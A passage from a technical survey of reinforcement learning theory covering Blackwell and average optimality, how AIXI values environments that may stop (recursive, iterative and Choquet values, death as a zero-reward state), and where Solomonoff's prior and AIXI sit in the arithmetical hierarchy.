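The threshold for γ depends on the process. It rises from about 0.9006 to 0.9954 if the walk takes 1,000 steps instead of 44, and approaches 1 as the walk gets longer. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite process has a "Blackwell discount factor" below 1, above which every discounted optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. An average-optimal policy can therefore be found by solving an ordinary discounted problem with γ above that factor. But an agent in an unknown environment does not know the threshold, and no single γ is high enough for all finite processes.

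Even an agent that knows the threshold must optimize very precisely. With γ = 0.901, walking 44 steps is worth about 0.0102 and staying is worth 0.0100. A policy that is optimal to within 0.001 may therefore stay forever and receive a hundredth of the best average reward. Denis proves this more generally and concludes that near-optimality for a suitable discount factor does not guarantee a good average reward.

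*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues for maximising average reward directly in tasks that never end. It points out that common algorithms find different policies depending on the discount factor, and claims that the average-reward problem always has an optimal policy among those an agent can represent. The leaving environment shows that this claim holds only under restrictions on the process.

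Blackwell optimality also removes the indifference to delay. Theorists compare policies with the same average reward by their bias, the expected total by which rewards exceed that average. An agent that receives 0 for ten steps and then always receives 1 has a bias of −10, while one that always receives 1 has a bias of 0. If the total oscillates, as it does for the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, the bias is the long-run average of the partial sums. Further criteria break the remaining ties, and Blackwell optimal policies satisfy all of them.

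*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that in processes where every state is reachable from every other, a bias-optimal policy satisfies the Bellman equations for average reward, and a policy that satisfies them has the highest average reward, but neither converse holds. For the same kind of process, *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) proves that a policy that satisfies the Bellman equations of one level is optimal in the sense of the level below, which was previously known only for the lowest level. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends Blackwell optimality to agents that care about risk as well as expected reward.

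Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use the same tie-breaking to shorten the reasoning of language models. Each response has a fixed maximum length and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so without discounting a long correct response is as good as a short one. They prove that for a finite set of policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 selects the most accurate policies and, among those, the ones whose correct responses are shortest on average. A factor that is too low may select a faster but less accurate policy. In their experiments on mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, discounting substantially shortened responses while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training.

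### Infinitely many states and hidden states

The proof for finite processes relies on there being finitely many stationary policies. The leaving environment has no optimal policy of any kind. Like the waiting environment, it can be written as a Markov decision process only with infinitely many states.

Other infinite processes have an optimal policy, but no stationary deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose an agent is on a ladder with infinitely many rungs. Staying on rung n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, and climbing to the next rung gives 0. A stationary deterministic policy either stops on some rung, with an average reward below 1, or climbs forever, with an average reward of 0. An agent that stays n steps on each rung n before climbing has an average reward of 1, but it has to count its steps.

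*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a stationary optimal policy may not exist even if costs are bounded. *Multimodal Remote Inference* (2025) makes the same point about processes whose steps can differ in length. It then proves that a stationary optimal policy does exist for its own problem, scheduling data transmissions, because the states, decisions and transmission times are finite and the errors are bounded.

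For infinite state spaces, researchers therefore often assume properties that they would otherwise need to prove. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that the Bellman equation for average reward has a solution, which makes the optimal average the same from every starting state. For finite processes, such a solution exists if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The leaving environment has no such solution, because the achievable average depends on when the agent left.

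Hidden states cause similar difficulties even when there are only finitely many of them. Suppose a machine starts out unready and becomes ready with probability 1/2 at each step that the agent waits, without any visible sign. The agent can switch it on once. If the machine is ready, the reward is 1 at every later step, and otherwise it is 0 forever. Waiting n steps and then switching it on gives an expected average reward of 1 − 1/2^n, and waiting forever gives 0, so there is no optimal policy. Although the process has only four states (unready, ready, running and broken), the agent has to act on the probability it assigns to the machine being ready, which can be 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so its decision problem has infinitely many states.

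An agent that counts to ten and then switches the machine on has an expected average above 0.999. More generally, Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) prove in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* that in every finite process with hidden states, policies with finite memory come arbitrarily close to the optimal average. But no algorithm can determine in general how high that average is, so an agent cannot infer from the existence of a good finite-memory policy how much memory it needs or when to stop searching for a better policy.

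## Environments that may stop: two definitions of value

The calculations so far have mostly concerned environments that return a percept at every step, but AIXI's mixture also contains environments that may stop. Theorists have defined infinite-horizon value for these environments in two ways, and the two definitions can lead to opposite actions.

### Semimeasure loss

After a history h and an action a, the semimeasure loss of an environment ν is the probability that no further percept comes:

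L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over all percepts e. An environment is a true probability measure if its loss is zero after every history and action. The universal mixture ξ never has zero loss, because for every history the class contains an environment that returns exactly the percepts in that history and then stops.

A designer cannot filter such environments out of the mixture, because a test for true measures would solve the halting problem. For any program p, there is an environment that at time t runs p for t steps, then returns a blank percept if p is still running and stops if p has halted. This environment is a true measure exactly if p never halts.

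No program can list exactly the true measures either, that is, all computable environments that never stop and no others. Given such a list, one could build an environment that ignores the agent's actions and returns one of two percepts at each step. At step t, it takes the t-th environment on the list and assumes that the agent always takes the same fixed action. It estimates, to within 0.1, the probability of the percepts so far followed by each of the two percepts, and returns the percept with the lower estimate. The t-th environment then gives the resulting sequence a probability of at most 0.6, while the new environment gives it probability 1. The new environment is therefore not on the list, although it is computable and never stops.

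An algorithm can list semimeasures by turning each program into one. It treats the program's output as rising estimates of probabilities and ignores every increase that would make the continuations of a history together more probable than the history itself. The estimates need not use up all the available probability, and the unused part is the loss.

### The two formulas

Let ν(e_t…e_k | h) be the probability that the percepts e_t to e_k arrive after h if the agent follows the policy π. The recursive value is

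V_rec(π, h) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_(k≥t) Σ_(e_t…e_k) γ_k·r_k · ν(e_t…e_k | h)

This definition multiplies each reward by the probability that the percepts up to and including that reward arrive, so every reward the agent receives counts, even if the environment stops later.

The iterative value, from Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, is

V_it(π, h) = (1/Γ_t) · lim_(m→∞) Σ_(e_t…e_m) (γ_t·r_t + … + γ_m·r_m) · ν(e_t…e_m | h)

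Here the whole sum of rewards up to step m is multiplied by the probability that all percepts up to step m arrive. As m grows, only histories that never stop contribute, so a reward counts for nothing if the environment stops at any later time. Leike and Hutter explain that the formula adapts the way game programs search. Such programs look ahead to a fixed depth m and evaluate the positions they find there, and the formula then lets m grow. (Their paper writes V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one, and Leike swaps the letters in his thesis.)

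The two values agree if ν is a true measure. In that case the probabilities of all continuations of a percept sequence add up to the probability of the sequence:

Σ_(e_(k+1)…e_m) ν(e_t…e_m | h) = ν(e_t…e_k | h)

The reward at any step k up to m therefore contributes the same amount to both formulas. Rewards after step m add at most Γ_(m+1)/Γ_t to the recursive value, which goes to zero as m grows.

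If ν can stop, the left-hand side may be smaller than the right-hand side. The difference V_rec − V_it is the expected weighted reward that the agent collects in histories that later stop, divided by Γ_t. With nonnegative rewards, V_it never exceeds V_rec. The two values are also equal if the environment gives no reward in histories that stop.

Leike and Hutter describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving forever. This is slightly loose, because the formula does not divide by the probability of survival. Suppose an environment continues forever with probability 1/2 and in that case gives a normalised total of 1. Its iterative value is 1/2, whereas conditioning on survival would give 1.

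### An agent that prefers 0.1 to 1

Leike and Hutter show with a small example that the iterative value can lead an agent to give up almost all of its reward. The agent chooses once between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment stops. The second gives 0.1, and then the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. With discount weights 1/2^t, the values are as follows.

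| Action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, then the environment stops | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward 0.1, then 0 forever | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The iterative agent takes the reward of 0.1, a tenth of what it could have received. Any positive number could replace 0.1, so the agent can lose almost all of the available reward. If the environment had a probability p of continuing after the first action, with no further rewards, the iterative value of that action would be p/2. The agent would then choose it only if p were above 0.1.

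The iterative value also makes plans change over time. It counts a reward only if the agent survives afterwards, but it leaves out past rewards, so the agent has no reason to protect a reward it has already received. Suppose the agent receives 1 at step 1 whatever it does. At step 2 it can take a safe action, which gives 0, or a risky one, which gives 1 but then stops the environment with probability 1/2. All later rewards are 0.

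- At the start, the plan to act safely is worth 1/2. The plan to take the risk is worth 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8, so the safe plan is better.
- After step 1, acting safely is worth 0. Taking the risk is worth 1/2 · 1/4, divided by the remaining weight of 1/2, which is 1/4.

No policy attains the optimal iterative value at both points, so no policy is optimal after every history in this environment, even though the weights are summable and the rewards bounded. Leike and Hutter apply the existence theorem for summable weights to the iterative value, but the theorem's proof uses the Bellman equation to combine the best plans for different histories. The iterative value does not satisfy that equation, although the recursive value does (hence its name).

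Under the iterative value, a best plan still exists from each single history. This is because the utility, which is the weighted sum if the history never stops and 0 if it stops, meets the weaker half of the continuity condition. The iterative versions of AINU and AIXI are best understood as agents that, after every history, take an action with the highest optimal iterative value, as in Leike and Hutter's formula for choosing actions. In the example, such an agent takes the risk at step 2.

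Leike and Hutter leave open whether a real environment could end. They prefer the recursive value mainly because it is easier to approximate.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best if the environment may stop, and an example shows by how much.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 stops the environment with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. With weights 1/2^t, always taking action 1 has a recursive value of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t only if it survives t coin tosses, so its value is

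2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

Mixing the two actions does not help, so the optimal policy always takes action 1.

If we subtract 2 from every reward, action 1 gives −1 at every step and is worth −1. Action 2 gives 0 until the environment stops and is worth 0, so the agent prefers action 2, which will end the environment.

Adding d to all rewards changes an action's value by d times the expected share of the discount weight that falls on steps the agent survives. This share is 1 for action 1 and 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 for action 2. The values are therefore 1 + d and 2/3 + d/3, which are equal at d = −1/2. For d below −1/2, action 2 is better, even while both rewards are still positive. With d = −0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, and the values are 0.4 and about 0.47. The better action depends on how the rewards compare with 0, because the formula implicitly gives every step after the stop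 a value of 0.

When rewards are negative, losses before a stop do not count towards the iterative value, because a history that stops contributes 0. If the reward is −1 at every step until the agent stops the environment, a plan to stop at step 1,000 has the same iterative value as a plan to stop at once. An agent that breaks such ties in favour of waiting never stops and receives −1 forever. Under the recursive value, the agent stops immediately.

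### Death as a state with reward zero

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the agent's chance of dying and compare this with the more familiar model of death as a state the agent can never leave. For any environment that may stop, they construct one that never does. Whenever the original would stop, the new environment returns a special death percept with reward 0 and repeats it forever. Every policy has the same recursive value in both environments, because the added terms in the sum are all 0.

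The construction also shows that rewards can be shifted safely if the reward for death is shifted too. If death gives −2 at every step in the shifted perilous environment, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 − 2 = −4/3, so action 1, which is worth −1, is again the better choice.

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. They assume that after every history, some action has a value other than 0.

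- If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately.
- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it has one.

An agent with nonnegative rewards is not always cautious. If action 2 in the perilous environment gave 10 instead of 2, always taking it would have value 10/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step.

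They suggest that the choice of reward range could serve as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to end its own operation once it became capable of doing so, without anyone having to specify in advance when it should. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a danger and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. The theorems concern only the end of the percept stream, not what else the agent might destroy to bring it about.

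AIXI does not know its environment and has to estimate its chance of dying. Its estimate is biased because it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with its normalised version, which divides the probabilities of the next percepts by their sum, so that it never stops. Each time the agent survives a risk, the normalised version becomes more credible relative to the risky one. If the agent survives ten uses of action 2 in the perilous environment, the relative credibility of the risky version has fallen by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, although the true risk of using action 2 again is still 1/2.

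They also prove that in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk goes to zero along histories that continue forever, whatever the true risk is. For an agent that always takes action 2, such a history has probability zero, so no actual run reaches the limit. But the bias appears after a few steps.

The estimate covers only the actions the agent takes. If the agent can either take a harmless action or jump off a cliff, and it never jumps, it learns nothing about jumping. Two hypotheses that differ only in whether the jump kills make the same predictions for the agent's history. The agent becomes sure that it will go on living, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it.

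### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match the chance of death. A program may stop returning percepts because it is stuck in an endless loop, which need not correspond to any danger. An environment can also represent the destruction of the agent's sensors as an endless run of blank percepts, without any loss. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth writes that he does not think anyone has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

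They instead interpret the loss as ignorance. A program that stops makes no prediction about what comes next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. A semimeasure then represents its core, the set of all probability measures that give each set of infinite histories at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

Take a single step with two possible percepts, A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. The compatible distributions give A any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If A pays 1 and B pays 0.4, the expected payoff is between 0.7 and 0.82. Wyeth and Hutter use the lowest value, which they compute with the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that need not add up. For a payoff f that is never negative, it is

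∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to ∞

In the example, the payoff is at least 0.4 whichever percept comes, and it exceeds 0.4 with a guaranteed probability of 0.5, so the Choquet integral is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7. The recursive value, which treats the stop as a payoff of 0, is 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.62. The Choquet integral equals the ordinary expected value for a true measure, and for the semimeasures considered here it is the smallest expected value over the measures in the core. An agent that maximises it therefore chooses the policy with the best worst case.

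Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards, the smallest of which is 0. The worst continuation of a history that stops is then a run of zeros, which adds nothing to the rewards already received. Under these conditions, AIXI acts the same way whether the lost probability represents death or ignorance.

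The perilous environment does not meet them, because its lowest reward is 1. In the worst case, an agent that always takes action 2 receives 2 at every step before the stop and 1 at every step from then on, which is worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the integral exceeds the recursive value here, but the integral also reverses the choice, since always taking action 1 is worth 1. The pessimistic agent takes the risk because the lowest reward it considers possible is 1. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, action 2 is worth only 2/3 and the agent avoids it, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

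Adding a constant d to all rewards does not change the worst-case agent's choice. Every distribution in the core is a true measure, so when the weights add up to 1, every expected value also increases by d. Negative rewards therefore do not make this agent try to reach the end of its environment, since stopping is never better than the worst continuation.

The table compares the values of always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 in the perilous environment. The last row gives the values after normalising the environment, which ignores the risk of stopping.

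| Treatment of the lost probability | Rewards 1 and 2: action 1 | Rewards 1 and 2: action 2 | Rewards −1 and 0: action 1 | Rewards −1 and 0: action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Recursive value | 1 | 2/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Choquet integral | 1 | 4/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The death interpretation allows a designer to give a stopped history any utility, for example a high one for an agent that should finish its task and end, whereas the Choquet integral always gives it the utility of its worst continuation. However, Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case value is easier to approximate than an expected utility with arbitrary values for stopped histories.

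Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and "not very deep". They concede that interpreting the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, because not knowing what follows is no reason to expect the worst. In his note, Wyeth is slightly more favourable and counts the result as some evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance, but he warns that the conference paper does not include complete proofs. The paper suggests looking for a well-founded way to normalise instead, but there seems to be no canonical one. The usual method, shown in the last row of the table, treats the perilous action as perfectly safe.

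## The arithmetical hierarchy as a scale of incomputability

Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value to the iterative one because the recursive value is easier to approximate, although the versions of AIXI that maximise the two values are both incomputable. The arithmetical hierarchy, which the logicians Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski independently introduced in the 1940s, ranks problems, including incomputable ones, by how many alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for all") it takes to state them.

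### Counting quantifiers

The hierarchy ranks sets of natural numbers. It covers every yes-or-no question about finite objects, because programs, histories and fractions can all be numbered. The computable sets are at the bottom. A set is computable if some program answers every membership question about it correctly in finite time, however long that takes. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, note that chess is trivial with unlimited computation, since a program could search the whole game tree.

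A set A is Σ_1 if there is a computable relation R such that

k ∈ A exactly when there is an s with R(k, s)

The set of programs that halt is an example. Program k halts if and only if there is a number s such that k halts within s steps, and one can check any particular s by running k for that many steps. If k halts, trying s = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually confirms this, but otherwise the search never ends.

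A Σ_n set can be defined with n alternating quantifiers starting with "there is", and a Π_n set with n alternating quantifiers starting with "for all". Negating a statement swaps the two kinds of quantifier, so a set is Π_n exactly when its complement is Σ_n. The programs that halt form a Σ_1 set, so the programs that never halt form a Π_1 set. The programs that halt on every input form a Π_2 set, because the definition says that for all inputs x there is an s such that the program halts on x within s steps. Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode a pair of numbers. Quantifiers with a fixed limit, such as "for all x below 100", don't count, because a program can check every case.

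A set is Δ_n if it is both Σ_n and Π_n. The Δ_1 sets are exactly the computable ones, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits to Emil Post (1944). If a set and its complement are both Σ_1, a program can search for a proof that k is in the set and a proof that it is not, and one search must succeed. The set of programs that never halt is therefore not Σ_1, since otherwise the halting problem would be solvable.

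Each level contains all the sets in the levels below it and some new ones. For example, the set of pairs of programs in which the first halts and the second does not is Δ_2, but neither Σ_1 nor Π_1.

### Oracles and hardness

In 1939 Alan Turing imagined machines that can consult an oracle, something that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. A halting oracle, for example, tells whether any given program halts. Turing did not say what an oracle is, except that "it cannot be a machine" (quoted in Getachew, 2023, *Turing degrees, The Arithmetical Hierarchy and Post's Theorem*).

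Post's theorem connects oracles to quantifiers. A set is Σ_2 exactly when a program with a halting oracle can list its members, and Δ_2 exactly when such a program can decide membership. For example, the set of programs that fail to halt on some input is Σ_2. A program with a halting oracle can check whether k halts on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and report k at the first input on which it does not halt. Without the oracle, it would wait forever for k to halt on that input. The same relation holds at higher levels, where a program that lists a Σ_n set may need an oracle for the hardest problems at level n − 1.

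A set B reduces to a set A if there is a computable function f such that, for every k, k ∈ B exactly when f(k) ∈ A. A set is Σ_n-hard if every Σ_n set reduces to it, and Π_n-hard if every Π_n set does.

The halting problem is Σ_1-hard. If k is in a set exactly when R(k, s) holds for some s, where R is decidable, let f(k) be a program that searches for such an s. It halts exactly when k is in the set. Deciding whether a program halts on every input is Π_2-hard. If k is in a set exactly when for all x there is a y with R(k, x, y), where R is again decidable, let f(k) be a program that, on input x, searches for such a y. It halts on every input exactly when k is in the set.

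Hardness is a lower bound, so a Π_2-hard problem can't be Δ_2. If it were, every Π_2 set would be Δ_2, and some are not. Many-one reductions also distinguish a problem from its complement, while an oracle for one also decides the other. For example, a halting oracle identifies both the programs that halt and those that never do, but the set of programs that never halt does not many-one reduce to the halting problem.

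### Functions with real values

Probabilities and values are real numbers, so the hierarchy does not apply to them directly. Leike and Hutter instead classify a real-valued function f by the set of pairs (x, q), where x is an input and q is a fraction, for which f(x) > q. They call f Σ_n-computable, Π_n-computable or Δ_n-computable if this set is Σ_n, Π_n or Δ_n, respectively.

The Σ_1-computable functions are the lower semicomputable ones. Whenever f(x) > q is true, a program can confirm it, so the largest q confirmed so far is an estimate of f(x) that never decreases. One example is the probability that a coin-tossing program halts. Simulating all possible tosses for more steps can reveal more runs that halt. After a million steps the estimate may be 0.3, but the true value could still be 0.9, because the remaining runs may halt later.

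An upper semicomputable function has falling estimates instead. A function with both kinds of estimate is computable, because the gap between them bounds the error. For a probability measure, rising estimates are enough, because the probabilities sum to one and lower bounds on some outcomes give upper bounds on the others. For example, if the only two possible percepts have probabilities of at least 0.30 and 0.65, the first has a probability of at most 0.35. Rising estimates are not enough for a semimeasure, because its probabilities may sum to less than one, and these upper bounds may then never converge to the true values.

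Leike and Hutter's definition has a flaw when f(x) equals q. Let f(p) be 1/2^s if program p halts at step s, and 0 if it never halts. Running p for m steps gives f(p) to within 1/2^m, so f is computable to any accuracy. But deciding whether f(p) > 0 is the halting problem, so f is not Δ_1-computable under their definition. We can fix this by calling f Π_n-computable if "f(x) < q" is Σ_n, and Δ_n-computable if both "f(x) > q" and "f(x) < q" are Σ_n. The levels below are defined this way. Leike and Hutter mention in a footnote that their results also hold under a slightly different definition.

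### Guesses that converge

A function f is limit computable if some program produces, for each x, a sequence of guesses that converges to f(x). Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. The guess will be close to f(x) if the program has run long enough, but there is no signal when it has.

The halting problem is limit computable, because an algorithm can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if the program halts. The guess changes at most once, but while the program is running, no algorithm can tell in general whether the guess is final. The time until the guesses are right for all programs of up to n bits grows faster than any computable function of n. If a computable function bounded that time, one could solve the halting problem by running each program for that long.

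With a halting oracle, we can find a guess that is within 0.01 of the limit. For each step k, we can write a program that searches for two later guesses that differ by more than 0.01. If the oracle shows that this search never ends, every guess after step k is within 0.01 of the limit. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* shows more generally that a real number is the limit of a computable sequence of fractions exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any accuracy.

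The limit computable functions are therefore the Δ_2-computable ones, and Δ_2 is the highest level at which an ordinary program can make guesses that always settle on the right answer. For example, one might guess whether a program halts on every input by answering yes each time it halts on another input and no while waiting for the next. If the program does halt on every input, the guess can keep switching forever. No other method works for all programs either, because the problem is Π_2-hard.

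### Policies as sets of numbers

A deterministic policy assigns one action to every history. To place it in the hierarchy, Leike and Hutter represent it as the set of pairs (h, a) for which the policy takes action a after history h, with each pair encoded as a number.

If the set of history-action pairs that defines a deterministic policy is Σ_n or Π_n, it is also Δ_n. If the set is Σ_1, a program can confirm which action the policy takes after each history. Confirming one action rules out all the others, so the program can decide whether any given pair is in the set. If the set is Π_1, a program can rule out every wrong action. With three actions, it eventually rules out two, and the remaining one must be right. The same argument works at higher levels, with oracles.

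Only the second half of this argument needs a finite set of actions. Suppose the actions are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each history names a program. The policy takes action s if that program halts at step s ≥ 1, and action 0 if it never halts. An algorithm can rule out every wrong action, so the policy is Π_1. But the policy is not computable, because computing it would decide whether any given program halts.

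With finitely many actions, the upper bounds on optimal policies are therefore all Δ levels. The next section derives these bounds, which include Δ_3 for AIXI and Δ_2 for its ε-optimal versions.

### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI's universal mixture extends the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences. For a string x, the prior M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, given random coin tosses as its program, produces output that starts with x. Sequence prediction involves no actions, so it is the simplest case in which to see how the levels arise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the levels for several versions of the prior.

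M is lower semicomputable because one can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−L) whenever the computer has produced x after reading exactly L bits. If programs of 5 and 8 bits have produced x so far, M(x) is at least 1/32 + 1/256, or about 0.035.

M is not computable. If it were, we could compute a sequence by always appending the bit with the lower estimated probability, as in the previous section's argument about lists of true measures, and M would give its first t bits a probability of at most 0.6^t. But if the program for this sequence had 500 bits, M would give every initial part of it a probability of at least 2^(−500), and 0.6^t is already smaller than that at t = 679.

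Prediction requires the conditional probability M(xy)/M(x), the chance that y follows x. The estimates of M(xy) and M(x) only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. If successive estimates of M(xy) and M(x) are 0.01 and 0.02, then 0.01 and 0.05, then 0.04 and 0.05, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.8. The ratio converges because M(x) is never zero, so the conditional probability is limit computable.

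Conditional M is not lower semicomputable. The 2017 article gives a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose a program could approximate every conditional probability from below. Starting from any string, it could try continuations until it confirmed one after which M gives 0 a probability above 1/2. Such a continuation exists, because M gives 0 a probability close to 1 after enough 0s. The program then appends a 1 and repeats the search from the new string. The resulting sequence is computable, so the probability M gives to each next bit must converge to 1. But M gives every appended 1 a probability below 1/2, and there are infinitely many of them.

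M is a semimeasure, because some programs print a finite string and then nothing more. The obvious remedy is to count only programs that print forever. This gives the measure mixture, usually written M̄:

M̄(x) = lim_(n→∞) Σ M(xy), summed over all strings y of length n

For each n, the sum is the chance that the output starts with x and continues for at least n more symbols. A program that prints x and then exactly 1,000 more symbols contributes only to the sums up to n = 1,000.

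M̄ is Π_2-computable, one level above M, which is Σ_1-computable. To confirm that M̄(x) is at least q, one has to check every n, and for each n wait until the estimates of the sum come close enough to q. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still print again, and determining whether it prints forever is as hard as determining whether a program halts on every input. *Computability of extender sets in multidimensional subshifts* (2024) describes an equivalent definition of the levels for real numbers, which counts limits. M is the limit of rising estimates, while M̄ is the limit of a falling sequence in which each term is itself a limit of rising estimates.

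This reasoning doesn't rule out an indirect method of approximating M̄, but Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal computers none exists. They take a Π_2 set A that is not Δ_2 and build a computer with a special program for each number n. The program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then another zero each time it verifies one more case of the "for all" condition for n. It therefore prints forever exactly when n is in A. All other programs come in pairs whose outputs are identical except that 0s and 1s are swapped.

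For n = 3, the special program has 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. If 3 is in A, M̄(11110) exceeds M̄(00001) by 1/32, and otherwise the two are equal. Given estimates that converge to M̄, one could guess that 3 is in A whenever the estimated difference exceeds 1/64. The same method would give guesses that converge to the right answer for every n, which would make A limit computable. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the result holds for every universal computer.

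Normalising M at each step also removes the missing probability. The normalised version uses only M's estimates, so it is limit computable, and Leike and Hutter note that it predicts just as well as M.

| Version of the prior | Probability of x | Probability of y after x |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ_1 | Δ_2 |
| M, normalised | Δ_2 | Δ_2 |
| M̄, only programs that print forever | Π_2 | Δ_3 |
| M̄, normalised | Δ_3 | Δ_3 |

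Like M̄, the iterative value leaves out histories that stop, and Leike and Hutter give this as the reason neither is limit computable.

### Should an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter assume that any ideal of a "perfect agent" must be limit computable. They argue that models like AIXI are meant to show how to solve reinforcement learning in theory, and that such answers are "useless" if an ordinary computer cannot approximate them. Leike repeats this requirement in his thesis. The requirement is an assumption about what ideals are for, and there are reasons to doubt it.

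An ideal can serve as a definition even if nobody can approximate it. No program can converge to the right answer, for every program, on whether it halts on all inputs, but programmers still require this property and prove that particular programs have it. Similarly, a theory of optimal agents can define what it means for one agent to fall short of another. Even the ε-optimal policies that satisfy Leike and Hutter's demand are defined by their distance from the optimum. Their papers describe AIXI as something that "can only serve as an ideal" but has inspired impressive applications, and cite a Monte Carlo approximation from 2011. That program works with a much smaller class of environments, so its usefulness did not depend on whether AIXI is limit computable.

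Limit computability also guarantees little in practice. An agent has to act on its current guess, and the guesses may take longer to become accurate than any computable bound. For example, we can solve the halting problem in the limit by guessing that a program runs forever and changing the guess if it halts, but this doesn't help us predict whether a program that is still running will halt.

The demand is more convincing as a way to choose between definitions that serve the same purpose. Normalised M and normalised M̄ are both true probability measures, and both learn to predict any computable sequence, but only normalised M is sure to be limit computable, and choosing it sacrifices no predictive power.

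## Upper bounds: fixed lifetime against discounting

To derive their upper bounds, Leike and Hutter first place the optimal value in the arithmetical hierarchy, then work out how much harder it is to choose an action than to approximate its value. The level of the value depends on the horizon and on which of the two definitions of value the agent uses. The bound for choosing an exactly optimal action is one level higher than the bound for the value, while the bound for choosing a nearly optimal action is the same as for the value. These bounds hold for every lower semicomputable environment, so they cover AIXI, whichever universal computer defines its prior.

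### Value with a fixed lifetime

With a lifetime of m steps, everything that can still happen after a history h forms a finite tree, in which the agent's actions and the environment's percepts alternate. For the iterative value, which counts rewards only if the environment does not stop, the best expected total is

f(m) = max Σ … max Σ (γ_t·r_t + … + γ_m·r_m) · ν(e_1…e_m)

Each "max" is over the actions at one step, and the "Σ" after it is over the percepts at that step. The last factor is the probability of all percepts up to step m, given the actions. The optimal value after h is f(m) divided by Γ_t·ν(h), where ν(h) is the probability of the percepts in h.

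A program can approximate each probability from below. Rewards are nonnegative, so the sums and maxima of these rising estimates also rise, and f(m) is lower semicomputable. So is the denominator. Their ratio can go up and down, like the conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's prior, but it converges. The value is therefore limit computable. (If ν(h) is zero, h cannot occur and the value after it is undefined. The universal mixture gives every history a positive probability.)

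Read literally, the iterative formula requires the environment never to stop, even when all weights after step m are zero. For a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter end the sum at step m, so the environment only has to continue until then.

They also make m an input to the problem. If m were a fixed number, say 100, the question would be trivial. There are finitely many histories before step 100, so a program could compute an optimal policy from a finite table that lists an optimal action for each history. We may not know which table is right, but computability only requires that such a program exists. With m as an input, one program must produce optimal actions for every lifetime. With discounting, the policy already has to cover infinitely many histories, so the problem needs no extra input.

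### What the limit over m adds

With discounting there is no last step, so the iterative value uses the limit of f(m) as m grows. This limit exists because later values of f can exceed f(m) by at most Γ_(m+1), the total discount weight after step m, which shrinks to zero. But f(m) can also fall as m grows, because each further step excludes the histories that stop there.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at step 1 and no reward afterwards, whatever it does. The percept at step n + 1 arrives once a fixed program halts on input n, and never arrives if the program runs forever on that input. With weights 1/2^t, f(m) is 1/2 if the program halts on all inputs from 1 to m − 1, and 0 otherwise. For a given m, we can compute f(m) in the limit by guessing 0 and changing the guess to 1/2 once all m − 1 runs have halted. With discounting, the value is 1/2 exactly if the program halts on every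 input, and whether it does is not limit computable.

The quantifiers show the same difference in general. Let φ(m,k) be the k-th estimate of f(m), let q be a nonnegative fraction, and let ψ(ℓ) be the ℓ-th estimate of q·Γ_t·ν(h). We can make both sequences rise strictly, so that they never reach their limits, by subtracting 1/2^k and 1/2^ℓ. For a fixed lifetime m,

value > q exactly when there is a k such that, for all ℓ, φ(m,k) > ψ(ℓ)

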